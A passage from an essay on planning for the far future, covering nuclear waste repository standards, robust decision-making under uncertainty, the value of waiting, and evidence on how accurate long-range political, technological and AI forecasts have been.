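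The answer changes easily. If the risk of extinction were 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the same world government would add 5 to the expected value. A planner therefore needs estimates of both the risk and the lasting harm that are accurate to within a few percentage points. Biologists might give her a rough figure for the risk, but nobody has a comparable source for how much worse a government would make every later century.

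Bostrom has suggested why precise predictions might be unnecessary. If likely futures are either very good or very bad, and good ones tend to improve until they are nearly as good as possible, then small differences between surviving civilisations will fade and avoiding catastrophe is what matters. Forethought rejects this view because a dictator might learn what is morally right and not care, or different groups might divide up space and use their shares in very different ways. The future could then end up anywhere between worthless and ideal.

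If Forethought is right, people can have a lasting effect in many more ways than by preventing extinction, but they also have to judge finer differences between futures that none of them will see. Its proposals therefore include postponing permanent decisions, for instance by temporarily banning claims to territory in space and writing treaties that lapse unless governments renew them. A temporary ban still needs an enforcer strong enough to uphold it, and that enforcer may not want the ban to end.

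## Planning for millennia without full foresight

Engineers who dispose of nuclear waste have to plan for thousands of years whether or not anyone can foresee them, because the waste already exists. Some of its behaviour is easy to predict. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,100 years, so three quarters of it will remain after 10,000 years and about three parts in ten trillion after a million. It is much harder to say who will be living above the waste by then, or whether they will know it is there. Regulators have therefore looked for plans that would keep those people safe whatever they are like.

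### American standards for 10,000 years and for a million

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed its first general standards for the most dangerous radioactive waste in 1982. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001) describes the two considerations behind them. Disposal has to isolate the waste for longer than any institution is likely to guard it, and the main danger is an accidental release. The government could therefore enforce a standard only while people were building and running a repository, and the standard had to allow for a lot of uncertainty.

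The 1985 version of EPA's standard for nuclear waste repositories limited how much radioactive material could escape in 10,000 years. EPA aimed to keep cancer deaths over that period below 1,000 for a repository holding 100,000 tonnes of fuel, an average of less than one every ten years. The chance of exceeding the release limits had to be below one in 10, and the chance of exceeding them tenfold below one in 1,000. Since nobody can prove that a repository will meet these requirements, EPA required only a "reasonable expectation" that it would.

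EPA also limited the dose to any individual, at first for 1,000 years. A federal court questioned that period in 1987, and in 1993 EPA extended it to 10,000 years. These rules govern the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), where the Department of Energy buries plutonium-contaminated waste from the weapons programme in a salt bed about 650 metres under New Mexico.

Congress ordered separate standards for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the site it had chosen for spent fuel from power stations. EPA's standards again covered only 10,000 years. In 2004 a court struck down that limit because, according to EPA's website, the National Academy of Sciences had recommended protecting people at the time of peak risk, whenever that came. The revised rule, EPA (2008), limits a person's dose from the site to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year from then until one million years.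 Americans receive about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

The later limit is almost seven times looser, which seems unfair to anyone who thinks that people matter equally whenever they live. The usual defence is that a dose calculated for the year 500,000 is a test of the repository rather than a forecast of somebody's health. No repository has yet had to meet the limit. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008, but the project, which had a groundwater standard covering a million years, did not survive the change of president, and the new administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010.

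### What scientists could assess and what they could not

The Academy gave its advice in a 1995 report, *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards*. The committee judged that scientists could assess most of the site's physical and geological behaviour for about a million years, because the basic geology would probably stay stable for that long. They could estimate how fast water seeps through the rock and how likely a volcano is to erupt through it. These estimates are uncertain, but geologists can base them on a record as long as the period they need to forecast.

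The committee found no comparable scientific basis for predicting where people would live, what they would eat or how often they would drill into the mountain, so regulators had to settle these questions as matters of policy.

EPA settled these questions by requiring the Department of Energy to assume that society, human biology, technology and knowledge stay as they were when it applied for its licence. The department must still vary the geology, water and climate in its calculations. It has to protect a hypothetical person who lives above the most contaminated groundwater, eats like the present residents of the nearby Amargosa Valley and drinks two litres of well water a day.

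Everyone involved knows that this assumption is false. It spares the department from predicting the growth of knowledge, which Karl Popper argued nobody can do. The assumption is cautious about medicine, since a future cure for cancer would make the waste less harmful than the calculation implies. But it may understate the risk of digging, because people might discover a reason to dig where nobody digs now.

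Experts disagreed even when they assumed that society would stay the same. According to *National Academy of Sciences Research Council Issues Recommendations on Yucca Mountain* (1995), the committee wanted to limit the risk to people living and working near the site, rather than to one maximally exposed individual. Thomas Pigford, a committee member, dissented, calling the committee's method of estimating people's exposure unscientific and much too lenient. The disagreement was about how hypothetical people near the site would live, which no measurement of the rock could have settled.

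### The driller who does not know

People who have forgotten the waste is there might drill into it while looking for water or oil. Nobody can predict how often this will happen, so EPA's rule for Yucca Mountain uses a single hypothetical event instead. The Department of Energy must work out the earliest time a waste container would be so corroded that a driller could go through it without noticing. It then assumes that someone drilling for water with present-day equipment goes through the container at that time, continues down to the groundwater, and doesn't seal the hole properly. The resulting dose must stay within the same limits of 15 and 100 millirem.

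The borehole test shows whether one ordinary mistake would make a safe repository dangerous, without estimating how likely the mistake is. Car makers similarly drive a car into a barrier at a fixed speed without predicting how its owner will crash. But a repository could pass the test and still fail in some other way. The test leaves out, for example, people who dig up the waste on purpose and the driller, who may bring some of it to the surface.

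At WIPP, which lies in an oil and gas region, the regulators did require a drilling rate. The department counts the deep holes that companies have drilled in the area over the past century and assumes that drilling will continue at that rate for 10,000 years. In its first application, in 1996, this came to about 47 holes per square kilometre over that period. By its 2019 application the figure had more than doubled to 99, mainly because oil companies had drilled many more holes. The count is an objective way to choose a number, but it is hardly a forecast. The invented borehole at Yucca Mountain better reflects how little anyone knows, although regulators can't use it to judge whether to expect one hole or a thousand.

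In February 2014, less than 15 years after WIPP opened, a human error unrelated to drilling released radioactivity there. Workers at the Los Alamos laboratory had packed a drum with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste, and the drum burst underground. The release was small, but the site stopped accepting waste for about three years.

### Warnings for people who cannot read them

Federal rules also require the most permanent markers practicable at a disposal site. Sandia National Laboratories asked two teams of experts to design markers for WIPP that would still work after 10,000 years. The teams' 13 members included astronomers, linguists, anthropologists and materials scientists. Kathleen Trauth, Stephen Hora and Robert Guzowski published the results in 1993.

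Both teams wanted pictures and messages in several languages, with simple warnings for anyone who came near and more technical information for those who could understand it. One team also tried to communicate without language, sketching a field of enormous stone thorns and a black slab that would get too hot in the desert sun to live or farm on. The team meant the shapes to convey, among other things, that "this place is not a place of honor".

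The oldest known writing is about 5,000 years old, half the age these messages would have to reach, and nobody could read it for well over a thousand years. Even a reader who understands a warning may not believe it. Some Egyptian tomb-builders carved threats against intruders, and robbers went in anyway. A huge and obviously expensive monument might even persuade people that something valuable lies underneath.

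When EPA certified WIPP in 1998, it rejected the Department of Energy's request to assume that warning markers would reduce the rate of drilling. The repository therefore has to meet the standard even if everyone ignores the markers. If they work, people will be safer than the calculation implies.

### Finland's repository

Finland has come closest to putting spent fuel underground for good. Its Onkalo repository, on the island of Olkiluoto, lies in bedrock that is 1.9 billion years old, according to tv3.lt's *Suomija ruošiasi tam, ko dar nepadarė nė viena pasaulio šalis*. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government granted Posiva, which built the repository, the world's first licence to operate one for spent fuel.

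Posiva can't start burying canisters yet because the Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, still has to inspect the site. The company has given no starting date, although its chief executive spoke to the American Nuclear Society in August of being ready by the end of the year (*Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment*, 2026). The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. Posiva expects to keep burying them until the 2120s, and will then fill in the tunnels and hand responsibility to the state.

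The plan relies on several barriers, which Mediafax's *O țară UE dă undă verde primului depozit geologic din lume* (2026) lists as canisters of iron and copper, a packing of bentonite clay, and 400 to 450 metres of rock. Jaakko Leino of STUK says that safety does not depend on any single structure or material. According to Posiva, the fuel will be about as radioactive after 100,000 years as the ore it came from, so the barriers are needed mainly before then.

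Several barriers are a sensible response to ignorance, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of three barriers has a 10 per cent chance of failing early. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in 1,000. Now add a 1 per cent chance of something that would defeat all three together. The chance of total failure becomes

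$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.011,$$

or eleven times as much, nearly all of it from the common cause. A fourth barrier would then hardly help if the same cause could defeat it too. The most useful thing to look for is therefore an event that nobody has listed and that would affect the metal, the clay and the rock alike.

Scientists still disagree about the listed events. Svenska Yle's 2021 article *Posiva ansöker om tillstånd att ta i bruk slutförvaringen av använt kärnbränsle* reports that some researchers warned the cast iron inside the canisters could crack. STUK's review was due to end in 2023 but ran until August 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*, the regulator could not finish until it had assessed and approved all of Posiva's application materials. STUK has now concluded that the facility meets the requirements, but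 Posiva must submit an updated case within ten years, and people can act on new findings until the tunnels close.

Nuclear waste is a favourable case for planning over millennia. The planners' aim is narrow: to keep a known substance away from people. They don't need to know whether nuclear power will have been good for the world by the year 12,000. They also chose a design that works without anyone's help. A constitution or charitable trust meant to last a thousand years can't work that way, because people have to carry it out.

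### Robust decision-making

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method called robust decision-making for plans in which people matter and nobody can agree on the odds. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts who use it look for a plan that would turn out acceptably in a wide range of futures, instead of first asking which future is most likely.

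Thorstad's *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* sets out the procedure, with flood defences for London as its example. The Thames Estuary 2100 project had to decide how to protect the city for a century, although climate models could not reliably predict local conditions that far ahead. If planners built the wall too low, the city might flood, and if they built it too high, they would waste billions of pounds. Applied to the wall, the method has five steps:

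1. Analysts build a computer model of the estuary and list some possible walls.
2. They vary the uncertain inputs, such as the rise in sea level, to produce a large set of plausible futures.
3. They run every plan through every future and score the results.
4. They look for the futures in which the leading plan does badly, and use them to design new plans, such as a low wall on foundations strong enough to carry a higher one.
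5. They repeat the process until the improvements become small or the analysis becomes too expensive.

One way to score a plan is by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best plan under consideration would have done. For example, if the choice is between a low wall and a high one, and the low wall would do better in some future, the high wall's regret in that future is the difference between the two.

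| | Small rise | Medium rise | Large rise | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plan A pays | 10 | 0 | −8 | |
| Plan B pays | 6 | 4 | 2 | |
| Regret of plan A | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Regret of plan B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A planner who wants to minimise her largest possible regret chooses B. She needs no probabilities to make this choice, but a planner who had them might choose differently. If medium and large rises are equally likely, A has the higher expected value whenever the chance of a small rise is above 7 in 11, or about 64 per cent.

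The choice also depends on which futures the analysts considered. Suppose they overlooked floods caused by heavy rain upstream, in which a high wall traps the water inside the city. If the outcome in that future is worth 5 with the low wall (A) and −10 with the high wall (B), the regret of B there is 15. That makes B's largest regret 15, compared with 10 for A, so the planner should build the low wall.

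The choice also depends on which plans are listed. Under the three original futures, a plan C of building nothing scores 18 if the rise is small, because the city saves all the money, and −20 otherwise. Its largest regret is 24, so nobody using this rule would choose it. But it raises the best possible result for a small rise from 10 to 18, which raises B's largest regret to 12 and leaves A's at 10. The planner therefore switches from B to A because of a plan she rejects. Robust decision-making does not have to use regret, and this switch is a reason to check its results with another score, such as the chance of a flood.

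A computer can search far more futures than a committee could. Ten inputs with five possible values each give nearly ten million combinations (5^10), but these differ only in those ten inputs. Deutsch's energy forecaster of 1900 could have run any number of combinations of coal, oil and wood, and none would have included nuclear power.

The fourth step can reveal some overlooked possibilities, especially if the analysts invite engineers and residents to look for flaws in the leading plan. It can uncover an unknown unknown, such as the trapped rainwater, but not an unknowable unknown.

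A plan may still cope with an event that nobody foresaw, if the event does its damage in a way the plan already guards against. A high wall keeps out the sea whatever made the sea rise, and a copper canister resists water however the water reached it. Planners can judge this fairly well for walls and canisters, but much less well for a government, which might fall to an army, a new religion or a kind of money that nobody has invented.

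Info-gap decision theory, a related method also discussed by Thorstad, needs a little more information. Planners start from a best guess and ask how wrong it could be before a plan stops being good enough. If the best guess is a sea level rise of 1 metre, a wall that copes with 1.5 metres leaves room for an error of half a metre, and a wall that copes with 2 metres leaves twice as much. This helps when the best guess is near the truth. A best guess of the sea level in 2100 probably is, but nobody can say how close a best guess of the population in the year 3000 is likely to be.

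### Heuristics for clueless agents

Thorstad regards these methods as heuristics, which are rules of thumb that make a decision manageable by leaving out some relevant information. On his view, they are ways of deciding and do not define what makes a decision right. A planner can therefore believe that the best plan has the highest expected value and still use robust decision-making because she can't calculate that value.

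*Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen 2020) applies the idea to people who can't tell which of their acts would be better in the long run. They may be unable to decide at all, or they may feel obliged to investigate every remote effect of what they do, which would leave time for little else. After rejecting earlier solutions, the paper distinguishes substantive rationality, which concerns the act someone chooses, from procedural rationality, which concerns how she chooses it. It can be rational to decide by a rule that simplifies or ignores the long-run effects, even if those effects matter most.

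Someone shopping for apples, for instance, can take the first one that is ripe, unblemished and cheap enough. Inspecting the whole shop might turn up a better apple, but it wouldn't be worth the time. Sometimes a simple rule even gives better results than a complicated one, because the complicated one fits chance variation in the data as if it were a pattern. Thorstad mentions dividing money equally among investments, which has compared well with more complex strategies. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal estimated in 2009 that an investor choosing among 25 assets would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data before a standard method of optimising her portfolio could be expected to beat an equal split.

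One reply is that people trust such rules because they have seen them work. *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses Holden Karnofsky's remark that following common-sense morality often seems to have unexpectedly good results. The post grants that there may be evidence for this in ordinary life, but asks why it should carry over to effects on the far future. Investors can compare the equal split with its alternatives every month, but nobody has ever compared two moral rules by their effects after a thousand years.

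Some of Thorstad's points support the objection. He accepts that a heuristic works well in some environments and badly in others, and he notes that institutions have to learn their heuristics because, unlike individuals, they can't inherit them through evolution. Learning requires feedback, and the first people to follow a thousand-year plan will never get feedback on how it ends.

The objection is strongest against someone who claims that a rule of thumb leads to good distant effects. Thorstad and Mogensen can defend a weaker claim. If neither a simple rule nor a long investigation would reveal which act is better over a thousand years, the simple rule at least takes less effort and may do better in the near term. That is a good reason for an ordinary person to stop worrying about whether to help a neighbour. It is less useful to a government deciding whether to make a treaty permanent,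 because the distant effects are the whole purpose of such a treaty and the government can study it for years. The subtitle of their paper limits the claim to "ordinary decision-making".

### The value of waiting

If people will know more later, they can postpone a choice. Suppose a government has to pick one of two permanent policies. One of them would pay 10 and the other −10, and nobody can tell which is which. Choosing now therefore has an expected value of zero. If the government waits, at a cost of 1, it will be able to pick the right policy 80 per cent of the time, and the expected value is

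$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 - 1 = 5.$$

The difference of 5 is the option value of waiting minus the cost of waiting. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument in 1974 about land that developers could not restore after building on it. If people may learn more about what the land is worth, leaving it alone has an advantage that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits omits.

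In the example, waiting is worthwhile only if the government will then choose correctly more than 55 per cent of the time. If it learns nothing, it pays 1 and still has to guess. People a century from now will know much more than we do about science, but they will be no better placed than we are to foresee their own next thousand years. Option value is therefore greatest when research can provide the missing knowledge, such as how fast copper corrodes, and smaller when each generation can foresee no more than the last.

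Somebody else may also decide in the meantime. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival imposes the wrong policy while the government waits, the expected value falls to

$$0.7 \times 6 - 0.3 \times 10 - 1 = 0.2,$$

which is barely better than choosing at random today. And the government that finally chooses will not be the one that waited. Its members may be better informed but want something different, and a choice that is correct by their standards may be a disaster by those of the people who left it to them.

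### Knowing what cannot be undone

People who follow the advice to keep their options open have to know which of their acts would close one. This can require foresight, even though the advice seems meant for people who can't see ahead.

A planner cannot avoid everything irreversible, because in one sense nearly every act is irreversible. Even a short drive permanently changes who will be born, and doing nothing has permanent effects as well. She therefore needs to know which irreversible changes will matter, and working that out is close to the long-range prediction she hoped to avoid. The owners of Newcomen's steam engines could see that they would never get the coal back, but not that burning it was changing the climate.

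A planner can sometimes tell that an action will be hard to reverse without forecasting its effects. A substance that breaks down slowly will stay in the environment, whatever it turns out to do there. Organisms that reproduce are harder to recall than machines that don't. An extinct species can't be brought back, and a secret can't be restored once enough people know it. A chemist in 1930 could have measured how stable chlorofluorocarbons were without knowing anything about the ozone layer, and might have asked for more tests before companies sold them in large quantities. But the same caution would have applied equally to many stable substances that turned out to be harmless, and the new refrigerants were safer in people's kitchens because they were stable.

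Some options also conflict with one another. Spent nuclear fuel still contains most of its uranium, and later generations may want it. Storing the fuel near the surface keeps it easy to retrieve, but someone has to guard it and repair the buildings for as long as it stays there. Sealing it in rock removes the need for guarding but makes the fuel much harder to recover. The better choice for keeping options open depends on whether our descendants are more likely to need the uranium or to lose the ability to maintain the storage. Finland chose burial because it judged that it should not rely on continued guarding, but it won't close the tunnels for about another hundred years.

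## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

When Philip Tetlock dismissed ten-year forecasts of politics and economics in 2015, he had few of them to check. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) compared 25-year forecasts that he had collected in 1988 and 1997 with what happened. Twenty-five years is only a fortieth of a thousand, but these forecasts are among the best data on how fast foresight declines, whether because of chaos, poor theories or the growth of knowledge.

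### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues collected answers from 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Some were specialists and the rest were well-educated generalists. In both years, they estimated how likely each of 21 possible nuclear powers was to declare that it had the bomb and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether part of a country would break away or a border would move. They chose probabilities in steps of 0.1 and spent about a minute on each country.

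India and Pakistan tested and declared nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea followed in 2006. None of the other candidates did. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including the break-up of Sudan and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory.

The main measure of accuracy was the Brier score,

$$(f - x)^2,$$

where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Answering 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25.

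| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rows give the score a forecaster would get by knowing in advance what share of the countries or borders would change, but not which ones. Nobody knew that in 1997, so this is a demanding comparison. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists had half the error of the base rate. The border forecasters had about a third less error than the base rate at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth less at 25, and specialists did no better than anyone else.

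These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing is predictable after ten years. They also show that forecasts can lose accuracy at very different rates on two sets of questions, even when the same people answer both.

Three commentaries appeared with the study. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues replied in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, using another measure, the area under the curve (AUC). If a government acts whenever a forecast reaches some threshold, lowering the threshold catches more of the real events but also produces more false alarms. The curve plots the real events caught against the false alarms. The area under it equals the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

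On nuclear weapons, the specialists' AUC fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75. AUC measures only how well forecasters rank the cases, so someone who halved all her probabilities would keep the same AUC even if her new figures were far too low.

The specialists' near-perfect record depends on three countries. Pakistan was the only one of the three to declare itself a nuclear power within five years of a forecast. Tetlock and colleagues note that a government acting on any specialist forecast of at least 0.3 would have caught 82 per cent of the five-year events. Pakistan's declaration was the only such event, so nine of the eleven specialists must have given it a probability of 0.3 or more.

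The researchers acknowledge that they also chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance, so they did not ask, for example, who would be president of the United States in 2022.

A single event could also have changed which group looked more skilled. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5 per cent on average, and the generalists put it at 13 per cent. None were used, so the specialists scored better. If any had been, the specialists would have scored worse, although their reasoning would have been the same.

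### Why expertise helped with only one of the subjects

According to the reply, the political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, argued in *What is predictable?* (2024) that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can go through them one by one. Borders change for many more reasons, and someone who understands Quebec may know nothing about Eritrea.

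Poast gives a similar explanation in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*. Nuclear weapons are a technical subject, so people who only read the news tend to underestimate how hard the weapons are to build. Fewer than a quarter of the specialists' forecasts above 50 per cent were false alarms, compared with almost half of the generalists'.

The third commentator, Etel Solingen, thought the generalists might have relied too much on one theory, in which any country with dangerous neighbours and enough money eventually wants its own bomb. The 25-year forecasts partly support her. Generalists gave Japan and South Korea a 10 per cent chance each, twice the specialists' figure. But they gave the three countries that did declare nuclear weapons only 51 to 54 per cent, compared with the specialists' 71 to 75. Iran is an exception, because specialists thought an Iranian bomb slightly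 more likely than generalists did.

If Treisman is right, the length of a forecast matters less than whether the causes it relies on will still operate at the date it predicts. The governments, alliances and sanctions that helped determine who built a nuclear bomb will almost certainly be different in a thousand years, so the specialists' advantage could disappear even though what they know about the physics of enriching uranium will still be true.

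### Forecasts of technology

Studies of technology forecasts disagree about how the time horizon affects accuracy. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate, as were those that used quantitative methods. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods gave the best predictions of when.

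Carie Mullins, one of the researchers on that study, later wrote *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which covered only forecasts of ten years or more and added subjects including population, energy and the economy. Mullins extracted 761 usable forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000 and could check 435 of them.

| Time horizon | Forecasts checked | Correct | Hit rate |
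|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 years | 47 | 16 | 34% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 42 | 33% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 94 | 36% |

Mullins allowed most long-range forecasts a larger error than short-range ones, which may be why accuracy doesn't appear to decline after ten years. Most forecasts counted as correct if the event came within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be three years out and a thirty-year forecast nine. Under the same rule, a thousand-year forecast of an event in 3026 would be correct if the event happened in 2726.

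The wider margin also makes it easier to be right by luck. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time, averaged over all horizons. She assumed that an event could fall in any of 59 years. A guess about a ten-year forecast can be right in seven of those years, a chance of about 12 per cent, and a guess about a thirty-year forecast in 19, or about 32 per cent. The ten-year forecasts therefore did almost three times as well as guessing, while the longest ones may have done only slightly better than guessing. Her figures are compatible with a substantial decline like the one Fye and colleagues found.

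Accuracy depended much more on a forecast's subject and method than on its time horizon. Forecasters were right 41 per cent of the time about population and 18 per cent about the economy. Those who extended measured trends were right 48 per cent of the time, and panels of experts 16 per cent. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report, so the low figure may reflect that report more than expert panels in general.

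In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 inventions that they considered very likely before the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, with wide differences between fields. If "very likely" meant a probability of at least 80 per cent, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident.

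### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far it could rely on long-range forecasts. He concluded that he had learned little from past forecasts. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) lists seven problems, the most serious being that forecasts were vaguely worded, lacked probabilities and were of unknown difficulty.

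One 1964 forecast was that "general immunization" against bacteria and viruses would be available in 2000. That could mean one vaccine against all of them, which nobody has made, or several vaccines in wide use, which doctors had long before 2000. People judging the forecast can therefore choose the meaning that supports their view of whether forecasting works.

Even a precise forecast can be hard to classify as right or wrong. A 1972 report predicted that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The actual figure that year was about 370, and it passed 380 around 2006. The forecast was wrong for 2000, but it was only about six years early, which is within Mullins's margin of about eight years.

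Few of the old forecasts came with probabilities, so it is hard to tell how well the forecasters judged their own knowledge. Someone whose predictions came true half the time judged hers well if she was 50 per cent confident in each, but was overconfident if she was 90 per cent confident. Muehlhauser found that forecasters usually gave no level of confidence or used words such as "possibly", which readers interpret in very different ways.

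Forecasters can also score well by answering easy questions. To find out whether they had any skill, researchers need to compare their forecasts with a simple baseline, such as a straight continuation of the existing trend or a poll of educated people at the time. Old reports rarely allow this comparison. Mullins used a random guess instead, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by it, which is a reason to treat the 12 and 32 per cent above as rough indications.

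Tetlock's study avoids most of these problems. Its questions were fairly precise, its forecasters gave probabilities, and it compared their forecasts with those of generalists and with base rates. Muehlhauser still worries that any such record may not apply to the questions a grant-maker faces, which are usually written in a hurry and often about things that have never happened before.

Forecasts can be scored only on questions that someone thought to ask. A researcher collecting forecasts about refrigerants in 1930 would have asked about leaks, prices and poisonings. The forecasters might have done very well on those questions, but nobody would have asked them about damage to the ozone layer. Records of past forecasts therefore leave out the consequences that nobody considered, and they probably make foresight look better than it is.

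### Recent forecasts about AI

Forecasts about artificial intelligence a few years ahead have been much less accurate than the nuclear specialists' forecasts over 25 years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-range questions, about the near future of AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems built by OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

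The same people forecast the best scores that AI systems would achieve on three standard tests. The superforecasters gave the results achieved by mid-2025 probabilities of 7 to 20 per cent, and the experts gave them 21 to 44 per cent. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred on all four questions. This is stronger evidence of error than one surprise would be, since events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen.

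That doesn't necessarily count against forecasts of slow variables. AI systems changed more in those three years than most national borders do in 25, so the AI forecasters had to anticipate more change. As with the planets and the weather, the number of years alone is a poor guide to how hard a forecast is.

However, fast-changing and slow-changing subjects can affect each other. The nuclear forecasts assumed that building a bomb would stay about as difficult as it was in the 1990s. If a new technology made it easy, forecasting the spread of the bomb would require forecasting that technology, and the spread would become as hard to predict as the technology. No such change happened over 25 years, but one is much more likely over a thousand.

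### From 25 years to a thousand

Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the average error at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it to 100 years. On this projection, after slightly more than 50 years the border forecasters do no better than someone who answers 50 per cent to every question. The nuclear specialists still do much better than that at 100 years.

Extending the same curve to a thousand years would be a mistake, because it approaches a Brier score of 1 as the time range grows. That is the score of a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong. A forecaster who knew she was ignorant could answer 50 per cent to every question and score 0.25.

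The questions also become easier again in the very long run. Each was about whether a change would happen within a certain time, and the chance of that can only grow as the time gets longer. Suppose each of the disputed borders keeps the same 22.5 per cent chance of changing in every 25 years. The chance that a border has changed reaches 50 per cent after about 68 years. At that point, a forecaster who knows only the base rate gets her worst score, 0.25. After 200 years the chance is 87 per cent and her score improves to 0.11. After 1,000 years the chance is above 99.99 per cent and her score is almost perfect.

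A forecaster would be right to predict that practically every disputed border on today's map will have moved by the year 3026, but that would not help her decide where to draw a new one. The Brier score can therefore improve as forecasts look further ahead, even while useful foresight disappears. AUC avoids this problem because it measures how well a forecaster distinguishes borders that will move from those that won't, and someone who gives every border the same probability cannot distinguish them.

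A forecaster's lead over guessing can be measured as AUC minus 0.5. For borders, this lead fell from 0.36 at year 5 to 0.25 at year 25. If it kept shrinking by the same proportion every 20 years, the AUC would be 0.51 after 200 years and indistinguishable from guessing long before 1,000. The nuclear specialists' lead fell from 0.48 to 0.47 over the same period, and the same calculation gives them an AUC of 0.67 after 1,000 years.

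The AUC estimate of 0.67 is very unreliable. The published figures have only two decimal places, and the rounding alone allows anything from an AUC of 0.56 to no decline at all. The estimate also assumes a constant rate of decline, which is arbitrary. Three horizons, the longest of them 25 years, are not enough to show whether accuracy will fall to chance or level off above it.

If the accuracy of long-range forecasts falls to chance for everything a planner cares about, they give her no reason to choose any thousand-year plan over another, and she has to decide on other grounds, such as the effects on people alive now. If accuracy settles above chance, an advantage as small as 51 to 49 could matter when the stakes are large enough. But she would need to know that she had this advantage, and nobody has tested whether forecasts over a thousand years provide one.

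If accuracy depends on the variable, a planner should base her plan on the variables that stay predictable and try to make it work whatever happens to the others. This case has the best support, because the nuclear and border forecasts already differed in accuracy at 25 years. Economic forecasts also differ by variable. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* compared six statistical models on ten variables. For variables that tend to return to a stable average, a simple model that assumes this return gave roughly the right range of outcomes 10 and 25 years ahead. For variables that wander without returning, a model that assumes random steps did reasonably well. A reliable range can still be wide, and for a wandering variable it widens the further ahead one looks.

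Forecasts do not necessarily become steadily less accurate over longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues report Treisman's finding that the effect of economic development on democracy was easier to predict over a long period than over a short one. Development can build pressure for democracy over decades, but whether a country becomes a democracy next year depends on a particular ruler or crisis. Few records of such political tendencies are long enough to show what happens over a thousand years.

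Sometimes the subject of a forecast disappears. Several of the forecasts that Mullins checked were about Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, and the forecasters had not foreseen that both countries would cease to exist. If two countries can disappear within a few decades, anyone forecasting which states will have nuclear weapons in 3026 may be wrong to assume that states will still exist.

### What evidence could settle the question

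The longest forecasts in these studies ran for 36 years, and nobody appears to have scored a set that ran for more than a century. A few longer forecasts can be checked this century. The people who answered Tetlock's questions in 1997 also estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within 50 and 100 years. Specialists and generalists gave almost the same figures, about 30 per cent by 2047 and 40 per cent by 2097. Even in 2097, a single yes-or-no outcome will be little evidence of who had the better judgement.

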